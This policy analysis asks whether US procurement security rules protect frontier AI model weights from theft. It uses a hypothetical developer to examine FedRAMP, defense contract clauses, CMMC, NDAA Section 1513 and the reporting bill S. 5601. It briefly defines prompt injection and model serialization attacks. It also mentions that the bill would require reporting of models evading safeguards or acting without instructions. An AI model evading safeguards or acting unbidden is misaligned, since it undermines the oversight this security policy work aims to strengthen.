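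According to Coalfire's *Highlights from OMB M-24-15*, most cloud companies build a separate copy of their service on isolated infrastructure instead of certifying the commercial one. Coalfire earns money from assessments, but JD Supra's *FedRAMP Rewritten*, a legal analysis, also describes this separation as common practice.

The choice affects how many of Marlow's weight-holding systems an assessor would examine.

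| Part of Marlow | If it certifies its commercial service | If it builds a separate government service |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial servers and their weight store | Assessed | Not assessed |
| Government servers and their weight store | None needed | Assessed |
| Release pipeline | Assessed | Assessed for government releases |
| Training cluster | Arguable | Arguable |
| Unreleased model | Not assessed | Not assessed |

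Certifying the commercial service covers the copy that serves most of Marlow's customers, and Marlow doesn't have to create another. Suppose certification reduces the yearly risk of theft from the commercial copy from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the risk for the research cluster stays at 10 percent. The chance of at least one theft would then be 10.9 percent, compared with 15.4 percent if Marlow built a separate government service instead. Certification might achieve less for the commercial service because it is larger and changes more often. But even if certification reduced that risk only to 3 percent, the chance of at least one theft would still be lower, at 12.7 percent.

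However, Marlow couldn't use a single service for both government and commercial customers at IL5, where only federal government users can share the hardware. The strongest controls therefore tend to improve the commercial copy's security the least.

OpenAI's 20x certification covers only the separate government versions of its products. In July 2026, OpenAI listed the ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform under SOC 2 and International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards instead.

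It is less clear whether the two versions share the servers that hold the weights. In an earlier edition of its help page, OpenAI called the government product "a configuration of ChatGPT Enterprise", and customers can convert an existing API account, which suggests that the versions share much of their technology. But OpenAI has also referred to FedRAMP "backend infrastructure", and a customer's conversations move to the government version while its files don't. If both versions load their models from one store, that store should be in the assessment scope, and commercial users benefit too. If they don't, OpenAI has an extra copy of the weights to protect.

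Anthropic's main government product, Claude for Government, is also separate from its commercial service. MeriTalk reports that agencies can also use Claude through certified services at Amazon and Google. Each arrangement may protect its own copy of Claude well, but none requires Anthropic to certify its commercial service.

An agency that didn't want to rely on spillover could try to add its own security condition for the research cluster. FedRAMP's May draft bars agencies from placing extra security requirements on a certified service unless the agency's head, or an authorized delegate, finds "a demonstrable need". That rule might not apply to the research cluster, which is outside the certified service, but a cautious contracting officer would probably seek the finding anyway.

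### Demand from other customers

Private buyers may start asking for a certificate that the government requires. Some evidence of this comes from Cyber Essentials, a UK scheme of five basic controls that some central government contracts have required since 2014. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's technology department, DSIT, reported that 15 percent of the scheme's users had made it mandatory for their own suppliers. In response to a separate question, 61 percent said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier.

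This could give Marlow a much stronger incentive than the government's spending. But the certificate would have to cover the systems that hold the weights, and a bank buying a chatbot mainly wants to know that its own files are safe. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen (2026), in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, note that a certificate under ISO 27001, a common information security management standard, can cover anything from one local office to a whole corporation. OpenAI's certificate names its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, according to the company's *Trust Portal*. A customer that asks OpenAI only for an ISO 27001 certificate can therefore get one without learning anything about the security of the systems where it trains its models.

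### How accreditation can leave other systems behind

A separate government service can work as intended without protecting a company's other customers. In September 2023 an intruder downloaded the names and email addresses of people who used the main support system of Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* explains that customers in its FedRAMP High and IL4 environments were not affected because they had a separate support system. Nextgov/FCW's *Okta breach includes theft of data on nearly all help desk users* (2023) reported that Okta's other customers on the affected products, including those at FedRAMP Moderate and IL2, were affected.

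Okta then announced shorter default login sessions for administrators at all its customers, citing NIST's guidelines. A federal standard influenced the commercial product here, but the breach probably did more than the certification to prompt the change.

Marlow could separate its government business further by putting it in a subsidiary with its own staff, logins and network. This would make citizenship and clearance rules easier to meet, but it would also remove most of the shared systems and people through which the research cluster might have benefited.

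Certification also takes up security staff's time. If Marlow has 20 security engineers and assigns six of them to collect evidence for assessors, the research cluster may get less attention for a year. Marlow could hire six more, but engineers who understand both large training clusters and security are hard to find. The work is less of a diversion if it produces something the research team can use, such as an automated check for unencrypted storage.

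Finally, managers may take a certificate as proof that the whole company is secure. Even a respected certificate evidently doesn't guarantee simple protections. Of the 53 organizations in DSIT's evaluation that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42 percent said they met only some of the UK scheme's five basic controls. But certification doesn't necessarily make people complacent. In the same evaluation, Cyber Essentials users rated their concern about attacks at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organizations that had never joined.

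### Studies of certification and breaches

The same UK evaluation offers the most direct evidence on whether a purchase requirement changes what a company does elsewhere. In late 2023, researchers surveyed 606 current and former users of Cyber Essentials and 516 organizations that had never had a certificate. Of the users, 35 percent first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. About 76 percent said they had taken security measures beyond the scheme's controls, such as penetration testing and staff training.

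These answers are consistent with spillover, but they don't prove it. The organizations reported on themselves, and users thought they would very likely have adopted the scheme's controls without certification. The evaluation didn't measure the effect on successful attacks, because attacks may be rare and victims may not disclose them. The scheme is also designed to stop common attacks from the internet, not targeted ones by advanced attackers, and more than two-thirds of its certificates go to organizations with fewer than 50 staff.

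British officials have made stronger assertions based on insurance data. The UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* said that certified organizations were 92 percent less likely to make an insurance claim. DSIT's evaluation cites an earlier figure of 80 percent fewer claims. Both figures may largely reflect which organizations get certified, since a careful company is more likely to apply and, even without certification, less likely to be attacked successfully.

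American hospitals provide a better comparison. Under a program to promote electronic health records, hospitals attested that they met certain standards, which were partly meant to protect patients' data. Compared with similar hospitals over time, those that attested to the first stage of the standards had fewer external breaches in the short term, but didn't improve further the following year. Accidental internal breaches rose at first and later fell. Attestation had no apparent link with malicious breaches by insiders, which is discouraging for the security of model weights because hundreds of researchers may have access to them.

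The controls themselves probably reduce breaches. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* uses an official survey of Israeli firms. In raw data, firms that spend more on security often have more incidents, because many of them start spending after an attack. The paper corrects for this with an instrumental variable, a factor that leads some firms to adopt more protections but shouldn't otherwise affect their chance of an incident, which it takes from questions about a cybersecurity directive. After this correction, firms that adopted more controls were less likely to suffer a breach. This supports extending good controls to the research cluster, but doesn't show that a certificate for another system would lead Marlow to do so.

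Research on ISO 27001 is even less useful here because much of it measures financial effects, and investors may value a certificate whether or not it keeps attackers out. Özmen and colleagues report that Tejay and Shoraka found no significant stock-market reaction to certification at 32 US companies, while Deane and colleagues found a positive reaction across 111 announcements.

Data on federal contractors also leave the question open. SecurityScorecard's *Defending the Federal Supply Chain* (2025) found publicly known breaches at 35 percent of the top 100 US government contractors, and only 15 percent of the breaches in its sample affected the government's interests. This might mean that contractors protect government work better than their other systems, or that most of their systems have nothing to do with the government. The report has no comparison group that could distinguish these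 explanations.

No published study appears to have measured whether FedRAMP certification makes the uncertified parts of a company more secure. There doesn't seem to be even a survey like the British one for AI developers.

### Why developers say they protect weights

Developers' safety policies usually link weight protection to what someone could do with a stolen model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organization METR, compares 12 companies' policies and lists weight security among their common elements. The policies set capability thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm and would need new safeguards.

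Anthropic followed this reasoning in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level in its own policy that is distinct from RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company expected its upcoming models to be increasingly likely to need the stronger protections. These protections include limits on data leaving its systems and a requirement that two people approve access to weights. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the security standard specifies which attackers it is meant to stop and requires Anthropic to document compliance when another company hosts its models. Unlike FedRAMP, the standard therefore starts from the threat to the developer's asset.

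California's SB 53, a transparency law in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers another reason to improve security because it requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic says its framework under the law includes weight protection and grew out of practices it already followed under its own policy. Its explanation doesn't mention FedRAMP or any other government accreditation. OpenAI presents its certificates on its trust portal as assurance for customers' data, and the portal's overview doesn't mention model weights.

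This is only weak evidence against spillover. A company explaining its safety policy has little reason to credit a sales requirement, even if it hired some of its engineers to meet that requirement. Claude also received FedRAMP High authorization in June 2025, a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3, so some of the same work may have served both. An outsider can't tell which of those controls Anthropic would have built without government customers.

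## Defense contract clauses and the contractor certification program

The Defense Department writes clauses into its contracts that apply to the contractor's own systems as well as the service it sells, so a contract could cover a developer's other systems directly rather than through spillover. These clauses cover laptops, email and engineering servers if they hold protected defense information. Marlow would have to secure its research cluster if the cluster held such information, so the clauses' effect on the cluster depends largely on whether model weights qualify.

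### The safeguarding clause

The main clause is DFARS 252.204-7012, part of the department's supplement to the federal acquisition rules. The department must include it in every contract except those solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items, according to *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, a page by ND-ISAC, an information-sharing group for defense companies. The clause protects "covered defense information", which includes every category of CUI. It applies to any unclassified system that processes, stores or transmits such information and that a contractor owns or someone operates for the contractor (Federal Register, 2016).

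Suppose the department hires Marlow to adapt a model for aircraft mechanics and sends it restricted repair manuals. Marlow must follow NIST SP 800-171 on any of its own systems that hold the manuals. The revision now in force has 110 security requirements. NIST drew most of them from the same catalog that FedRAMP uses, but kept mainly those that protect confidentiality. They suit model weights well, because stealing a copy of the weights is a breach of confidentiality.

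If Marlow stores the manuals with an outside cloud provider, it must make sure the provider's security is equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate baseline. This rule covers cloud services Marlow uses for its own work, not those it sells to the department.

Marlow must also report any cyber incident affecting these systems or the manuals within 72 hours of discovering it. It must give the department any malicious software it isolates and, on request, access to the affected equipment. *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) defines compromise to include copying information to unauthorized media, so a theft would qualify even if the thief changed nothing. If Marlow passes the manuals to a subcontractor, it must put the same clause in the subcontract.

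### The three CMMC levels

The department long relied mainly on contractors' own reports that they followed the list. It created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check those reports. Under the contract rule in the Federal Register (2025), the contracting officer fills in the CMMC level that each contract requires.

| Level | Information protected | Requirements | Who assesses | Status since July 2026 |
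|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The contractor | In force |
| 2, self-assessed | CUI | 110 | The contractor | In force |
| 2, certified | CUI | 110 | An independent assessor | Suspended |
| 3 | CUI that most needs protection from advanced attackers | 110, plus 24 more | The department's own assessment center | Suspended |

Federal contract information is nonpublic information that the government gives a contractor, or that the contractor generates for the government, under a contract. Even an email about a delivery date can qualify. The 24 extra requirements at Level 3 come from a separate NIST publication on advanced attackers, so Level 3 is the most relevant level for a developer concerned about a foreign intelligence service.

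An assessment covers only the systems that handle the protected information and those that support or secure them. Marlow could put the repair manuals on a small, separate network and have only that network assessed.

### The suspension of outside assessments

The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase I, which began on 10 November 2025, relies on self-assessments. Phase II was due in November 2026 and would have required independent assessments of contractors that handle CUI. According to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Phase III would have introduced Level 3 reviews in November 2027, and Phase IV would have extended the program to all covered contracts in November 2028.

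On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the remaining phases. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that the program imposed "significant and often prohibitive burdens", especially on small businesses and newcomers, according to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. Contracts can now require nothing stricter than self-assessments, and contracting officers must remove stricter requirements from existing contracts, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains. The safeguarding clause and the 110 requirements still apply, and the department still carries out some assessments itself.

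According to CSIS, the contractor certification program had 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors by late 2025, and the Government Accountability Office warned that the Defense Department hadn't shown this was enough.

Davies set up a task force to review the program in 60 days and asked contractors for their views. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that she had over 1,100 responses by September, and that more than half supported the pause. But the responses may not support the department's reasons for it. *CMMC Pause*, a summary of news reports by the security vendor Hive Systems, says many respondents complained about the cost of software licenses, specialized systems and documentation. Much of that expense comes from security measures that contractors have been required to take for years, and suspending assessments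 doesn't remove it.

The task force has proposed options but no final reform. The options include clearer marking of CUI, more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and a narrower restart of Phase II. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Phase II was still on hold on 18 November, when small contractors told a House subcommittee that unclear marking forces them to secure far more than they need to.

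Some private buyers still want the certificate. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by Redspin, an assessment firm that benefits from demand for CMMC. Only 10.6 percent of subcontractors in the survey said the larger companies they work for had paused their CMMC requirements, so an AI developer that supplies a model through a large defense company might still need an outside assessment.

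### The proposed government-wide rule

In June 2026 the government proposed a rule that would set CUI requirements for contractors across all agencies and move those contractors to Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171. The Defense Department still requires Revision 2, under a standing exception described in ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*. Without that exception, contractors would have to follow whichever revision was current when the department invited bids.

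Revision 3 has 97 requirements, fewer than Revision 2, but it isn't necessarily weaker, because NIST combined some requirements and added others. It also lets agencies set some values, such as how quickly a contractor must disable an unused account, so its strength would depend partly on what they choose.

The proposed rule's wider reach probably matters more to AI developers than the new list. A developer that fine-tunes a model on a civilian agency's CUI would face standard duties similar to those a defense contractor faces now. But a rule about CUI wouldn't by itself protect model weights that contain no CUI.

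### False claims and self-assessment

With most outside assessments suspended, the department depends heavily on contractors to report their own security honestly. The False Claims Act punishes companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. The government can recover up to three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A whistleblower who brings a successful case gets a share of the recovery.

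The case of LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, shows how far a self-assessment can differ from an independent one. Under the department's scoring method, a contractor scores 110 if it meets all 110 requirements, and loses one, three or five points for most requirements it misses. The lowest possible score is -203. LOGZONE gave itself 110 in October 2021, but the department's assessors gave it -170 in February 2024. Mondaq's *Logged Out* reports that LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to settle the government's allegations, almost three-quarters of the roughly $682,000 it had received under the contracts.

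In November 2026 the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million, the largest public settlement of this kind. The government alleged that, among other failures, they had stored defense information with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the FedRAMP Moderate standard. The companies didn't admit liability. Their former security director brought the case and will receive $2.35 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026). The law firm counts 17 settlements under the Justice Department's cyber-fraud initiative since 2021, including 11 in cases that whistleblowers started.

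The government doesn't need to show that anyone stole anything, so an engineer could report Marlow's unlisted test server before a thief found it. But Marlow would be liable only if it had broken a requirement that covered the server and made a false claim about it.

The possible damages also depend on what the government paid. If a department paid Marlow $2 million and got nothing of value in return, triple damages would be about $6 million. If Marlow had sold its service for $1, the government would have almost no loss to triple, though Marlow could still face penalties and harm to its reputation.

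### Whether model weights qualify

No published rule appears to settle whether model weights are covered defense information. To meet the safeguarding clause's definition, weights would have to be controlled technical information or belong to another category of CUI. They would also have to be connected to the contract, either because the department supplied them or because the contractor developed, used or stored them to perform the work.

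Marlow's weights are easy to connect to the contract because the company uses them whenever its model answers a question for the department, even if it finished training years before the contract began.

It is much harder to show that the original weights are CUI. The federal CUI regulation excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and neither received from the government nor created for it. Marlow trained its general model for its own business, so those weights are outside the definition, even if a foreign state might want them.

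Marlow's model weights do not seem to qualify as controlled technical information. They could plausibly count as technical information, since the examples in *Subpart 204.73* of the DFARS include data sets, source code and executable code. (The department has since moved this subpart to a new part of its rules.) But controlled technical information must also have a military or space application and be subject to restrictions on its release. A model that finds software flaws may well have a military application, but Marlow's decision to keep it secret is a business choice, not a government restriction.

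The clause limits what the government may do with a contractor's own trade secrets after the contractor submits them in an incident report. The government must therefore protect some of Marlow's secrets, but the clause doesn't require Marlow to protect them itself.

Fine-tuning makes it less clear whether a model's weights are CUI, because the tuned weights may reveal parts of the restricted manuals. Marlow might test the model with thousands of prompts, recover nothing, and argue that it had learned only how to diagnose faults, but a cleverer prompt might still recover a page. The safest course is to treat the tuned weights as CUI, and the department could settle the matter by marking them that way in the contract.

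Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store what the model learns in a small separate file called an adapter. If Marlow used one of these methods, it could argue that only the adapter contains CUI. It would still need to protect the whole system that runs the model, because the adapter has to be on that system, but the original weights on the research cluster would contain nothing from the manuals.

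### Three contracts

Suppose first that the department buys the same model Marlow sells to everyone else. The weights aren't covered defense information, so the safeguarding clause doesn't require Marlow to secure the cluster where it trained them. If the department's staff type CUI into the model, the rules for the government cloud protect those prompts. Marlow may still hold some federal contract information, such as emails about the sale, and have to meet the 15 Level 1 requirements on its office systems.

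Next, suppose the department pays Marlow to tune the model on the repair manuals. The systems used for tuning must meet the 110 requirements. As with FedRAMP, Marlow would probably tune a copy of the model on a separate network to keep its research cluster out of scope. If someone stole the tuned model, Marlow would have 72 hours to report it. If someone stole the original from a research cluster that held no CUI, the clause wouldn't require a report, although the thief would have nearly everything that makes the tuned model valuable.

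In the third contract, Marlow trains a new model for the department to identify warships in radar images. Marlow creates the weights for the government, they have a military application, and the department restricts their release, so they would very probably be controlled technical information. The clause would cover the cluster where Marlow trains the model and every backup and test copy. This is the clearest case of an ordinary defense clause protecting weights where a developer trains and stores them. A model that sorted travel claims would be less likely to qualify, even under a similar contract, unless its training data included CUI.

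The third contract is also the least likely to involve a frontier model. Training one would probably cost more than the ceiling of any of the department's 2025 awards. Adapting a model that a developer had already trained for commercial customers would be much cheaper.

### Off-the-shelf sales and other transactions

Contracts solely for COTS items are exempt from both the safeguarding clause and the CMMC clauses. The acquisition rules define a COTS item as an item of supply that a company sells in substantial quantities on the commercial market and offers to the government without modification. A model packaged to run on customers' own servers could meet this definition. Access to a model over the internet looks more like a service, so a contracting officer might reasonably refuse the exemption.

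The exemption for commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) products removes very little protection for model weights. The clauses wouldn't have covered the weights of an unmodified commercial model anyway, and the exemption wouldn't apply to a model that Marlow tuned or built for the department.

Other transaction agreements, such as OpenAI's 2025 award, are a more serious gap, because the safeguarding clause applies to them only if the department writes it in. The prototypes they fund often involve adapting a model to defense data or building a new one, so these projects are the most likely to produce weights that the clause would cover. Under federal policy, agencies are supposed to agree on protections before sharing CUI with an outside organization, so an agreement that involves CUI should contain similar terms, but outsiders usually can't check whether it does.

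The same freedom lets the department go beyond the standard clauses. It could require Marlow to limit who can copy the original weights, and to report their theft from any system, without arguing that the weights are CUI. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act, which would extend CMMC to AI, could lead to a standard requirement.

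## Laws and bills that put model weights into defense contracts

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI that the department acquires and to make contractors follow it. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this "an important first". The section lists model weights among the things to protect, so nobody has to show that they are controlled unclassified information (CUI) or that their loss would expose the department's files. But it does not make clear which copies of the weights it covers, and the department still has to turn the requirement into contract terms.

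### What Section 1513 requires

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), a page in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the section's two main definitions in full. One defines covered technology as an AI system "acquired by the Department of Defense", along with all the components involved in developing and deploying it. Congress listed five kinds of component: source code, model weights and other numerical parameters, details of the methods used to build the system, the data used in its development, and software for evaluating whether it is trustworthy.

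A covered entity is anyone whose "contract or other agreement" with the department involves developing, deploying, storing or hosting covered technology. The phrase "other agreement" appears to include other transactions (such as OpenAI's 2025 award), which the safeguarding clause doesn't automatically cover.

The framework must address insider threats, supply-chain risks, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems, as well as monitoring and incident reporting. As far as feasible, the department must draw on NIST's SP 800 series, which includes the federal control catalog, and build the framework as an extension of existing programs such as CMMC. It must then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action", to require covered entities to comply. That could include writing the same terms into other transaction agreements. The section does not exempt commercial off-the-shelf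 products.

Congress told the department to give priority to the most capable systems, which skilled attackers are likely to want most. The strictest requirements on contractors for these systems must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". "Similar" presumably allows rules less disruptive than those for the department's Secret cloud, but Congress didn't say how much less, or whether existing federal controls would be enough.

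The Secretary must also weigh the security benefits of the requirements against how much they would slow AI development, and tailor them narrowly to the technology and tasks involved. For example, requiring a second person to approve any copying of Marlow's weights would delay a few researchers by minutes, while moving all research into a closed building would delay every project by months. This duty favors the approval requirement, even if the closed building would stop more attackers.

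### Theft as a risk in itself

FedRAMP's scope rule and the safeguarding clause are both based on the government's information, so neither accounts for how much a foreign state would want Marlow's model. Section 1513 requires security to be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks of the technology "being stolen or tampered with".

Section 1513 could greatly increase the security required in a contract for ordinary office work, such as editing public leaflets. The leaflets alone would call for few controls, but under Section 1513 the model's value to a thief is also a reason for strong ones. If the office used a small, openly released model instead, the weights would not need to be kept secret, though the office would still have to guard against tampering.

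Congress didn't apply this idea consistently. According to the section's opening sentence, the framework is meant to reduce risks to the department "from the use of such technologies". A theft of weights from Marlow's research cluster wouldn't result from the department's use of the model, and it might not affect that use. A contractor who wanted to limit the framework to the government deployment would probably cite this sentence first.

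### What the department has "acquired"

Under the broad reading of "acquired", the framework covers everything that went into a model the department buys, wherever the developer keeps it. The list of components is the best evidence for this reading, because a customer doesn't normally receive the developer's training data or research methods. If Congress had meant only the copy on the department's servers, most of the list would have little to apply to. Congress also described weights as numerical parameters, without limiting them to a file in a particular place. The master copy on Marlow's cluster has the same parameters as the delivered copy, so stealing it would give a rival state the same model.

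On the narrow reading, the framework covers only what the contractor supplies or does for the department. Congress described it as covering AI systems "of the Department of Defense", and the item on insider threats refers to the department's workforce, not the contractor's. A company is a covered entity only if it develops, deploys, stores or hosts the technology under its agreement with the department. Marlow trained its general model for its own business before the agreement. If the agreement only requires Marlow to host the model, narrowly tailored requirements might cover only the hosting.

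| Part of Marlow | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the government cloud | Covered | Covered |
| Master copy of the same model | Covered | Not covered |
| Its training data and source code | Covered | Covered only if Marlow builds the model under the contract |
| Model that the department rents through an API | Covered | Arguably a service, not an acquired system |
| Next, unreleased model | Usually not covered | Not covered |

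The broad reading is more convincing for the master copy. The list of components could be meant only for models built to order, such as one that finds warships in radar images, but Congress told the department to give priority to the most capable systems, which are mostly general models that developers train for all their customers. A framework that left out the master copies of these models would do little about the thefts that Congress seems to have had in mind. The Secretary could still choose a narrower rule by relying on his duties to tailor the requirements and consider their cost.

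A model rented through an API is a less clear case. The department receives the model's answers but never its weights, so Marlow could argue that the department has acquired a service rather than a model. However, federal acquisition rules have long treated buying services and leasing goods as forms of acquisition. Congress also included companies that host a model, which is what a developer does when it sells access through an API. Marlow could respond that "hosting" means storing a model that belongs to the department. A separate Senate bill, S. 4656, avoids this dispute because its definition of a covered contract, in the text published by GovInfo, includes the "hosting, integration, or provision" of a model for the department's use.

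The next model is the hardest to include, because the department can't have acquired something that Marlow hasn't sold. It might still be included if Marlow used it to build the model it sold. Developers often make smaller models by distilling larger ones. If Marlow did this, the larger model would have been involved in developing the acquired system, and an official could reasonably call it a component. Otherwise, the broad reading would protect the unreleased model only indirectly, by making Marlow secure the cluster that holds the current model, if the next model was stored there too.

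Even the broad reading leaves a gap for indirect sales. If Marlow sold only through a cloud company, it might have no agreement with the department. Its weights could then be covered technology even though Marlow was not a covered entity. Congress didn't mention subcontractors in Section 1513, so the department would have to close this gap by applying the contract clause to them, as it did with the safeguarding clause.

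### Progress since December 2025

Section 1513 doesn't directly bind Marlow. The department has to write the framework and then put it into its contracts, and Congress set no deadline for either step. The only deadline was 16 June 2026, for the Secretary to give the congressional defense committees a progress update. It is unclear whether he did, and Congress didn't require him to publish the update. It is also unclear whether the department has drafted a framework or opened a DFARS case, the formal process for changing its contract rules.

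Judging by CMMC, the wait could be long. Crowell & Moring traces that program to the defense act for fiscal 2020 and notes that it became final only in the autumn of 2025. At the same pace, an AI security clause would arrive around the end of 2031, after developers had replaced today's models several times. Unless the department restarts CMMC's outside assessments, an AI framework built on that program would rely mostly on developers' own reports about their security.

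Section 1512 of the same act has firmer deadlines but doesn't impose duties on contractors. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), it gave the department 180 days to adopt a cybersecurity policy for its AI systems and the models it uses for national defense. The policy must address attacks such as tampering, prompt injection (hiding instructions in what a model reads) and model extraction (copying a model's abilities, for example by distillation). It must also cover model serialization attacks, which hide harmful code in a saved model file so that it runs when a user loads the file. These attacks mainly threaten systems the department uses, though better checks on incoming files might expose weaknesses at the developer that supplied them.

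The department also had to review its AI security practices and report to the armed services committees by 31 August. About three weeks before that date, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still to come. It is not established whether the department has since issued the policy or delivered the report. The report could be important for weights because Congress asked the department to identify gaps in its security and any further legal powers it needs. Officials who thought that "acquired" was too narrow to cover the master copy could use the report to ask for clearer wording.

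Other parts of the act could supply material for the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a team that will set department-wide standards for assessing AI models, including security requirements. The act also requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. That guidance would address the relevant attackers, but a developer could ignore it unless a contract required compliance.

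### The defense act for fiscal 2027

Congress was still working on the next defense act at the beginning of December 2026. The House had passed its version by 216 votes to 212 (CHRO Association, *NDAA buyback fight moves to the Senate*). A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, with 50 in favor and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In late November, Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that work on a negotiated text was underway. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers as still trying, on 1 December, to add export controls to the year-end bill.

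The House adopted two amendments on the security of AI developers, both by voice vote as part of a larger group, according to *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments. One, from Representative Erin Houchin, directs the department to assess whether existing security frameworks and tools for AI data centers can deal with espionage by foreign states. The other, from Representative Ronny Jackson, directs it to issue guidance for AI contractors on insider threats and espionage.

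Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), submitted in June, would cover "associated development infrastructure" as well as AI systems, and calls for guidance that identifies models and training infrastructure needing stronger security. This wording would include Marlow's research cluster much more clearly than Section 1513 does. But the guidance would be voluntary, and the text specifically rules out any duty to adopt its measures. Congress would get a report on the results by July 2028.

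The House bill could also make it harder to impose contract conditions on AI developers. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that one section would limit the use of certain contract clauses for commercial products. Frontier models are mostly commercial products, so a future AI security clause might need an exception. But Field says the bill would also set up a team to deal with the backlog of DFARS changes, which might get such a clause written sooner.

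The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* summarizes two other AI provisions that a House subcommittee added to its part of the bill. One would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. It would cover incidents that arise during development, but the summary doesn't extend it to a developer's work for other customers. The other provision would help the department approve and deploy new models quickly. If officials had to approve a new model within days, they would have little time to ask how the developer had stored it.

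### Who would report under S. 5601

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 29 September 2026. Under their bill, S. 5601, large AI contractors would have to report how they protect their models. The Vanguard USA, a news site, sets out two tests for deciding which companies it covers:

- The company has entered, or seeks to enter, defense contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them.
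- The company and its affiliates spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or the company uses a model from a developer that did.

A company has to meet both tests. The first adds contracts together, so a developer couldn't avoid it by splitting a large deal into smaller ones. It also applies to bidders, so the department could see their reports before choosing a supplier. Most leading developers would easily meet the spending test, but a smaller developer with a valuable model might not, even if its security was worse.

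Under the second test, the bill would also cover a software company that builds on someone else's model. Suppose such a company has a $300 million defense contract for a planning tool that runs on Marlow's model, and Marlow has no defense contract of its own. The company would have to report, but it may know little about who can copy the weights on Marlow's research cluster. It could ask Marlow for this information as a condition of their deal. If Marlow refused, the company might have to choose another model or submit an incomplete report.

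The Secretary would have to issue rules on what companies report within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The reports would cover staff vetting, access controls, supply-chain security, and measures to prevent model weights from being stolen or tampered with. Companies would submit this information with each bid and certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate and complete.

The bill has separate rules for urgent problems. A company would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk, and the Secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. According to Vincent, companies would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behavior by a model once they knew the problem was material. Such behavior could include evading safeguards or acting without instructions.

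The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, so Gillibrand will be in the majority by then. The sponsors could also try to attach the bill to a defense authorization act. Jackson's amendment resembles the voluntary guidance in S. 5601 but would not require companies to report anything.

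### A duty to report and a duty to secure

Suppose Marlow lets 300 researchers copy its weights and doesn't limit how much data can leave the research cluster. It could comply with S. 5601 by reporting both facts accurately every 90 days, without changing anything at the cluster. A strong Section 1513 clause might require it to cut the number of people with access and limit data transfers.

A reporting duty can still lead to better security. To answer the department's questions, Marlow would have to find out who can reach its weights, and might discover that 80 of the 300 people with access no longer need it. An executive who had to certify the list every three months would have a good reason to shorten it. The department could also use the information to compare bidders, refuse a careless one or negotiate stronger terms. But it has been keen to get advanced models quickly, so it may not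 be willing to do this.

The 72-hour rule is less useful for a developer that monitors its systems poorly, because the deadline starts only when the company discovers a problem. If a thief copied the weights and Marlow kept no records of large transfers, Marlow might never have anything to report. A company with excellent monitoring would discover more incidents and could look worse than one that noticed nothing. The department could partly correct for this by asking every company how it would detect a theft and having an outside team test the answer.

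The reports would also need protection, because together they would describe how the largest developers guard their weights, who has access and what has gone wrong. A foreign intelligence service could use them to choose which developer to attack and whom to recruit. The department could reduce this risk by collecting only what it needs and storing the reports on a classified network, though that would make them harder to share with the officials who award ordinary contracts.

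### The sponsors' case and industry's objections

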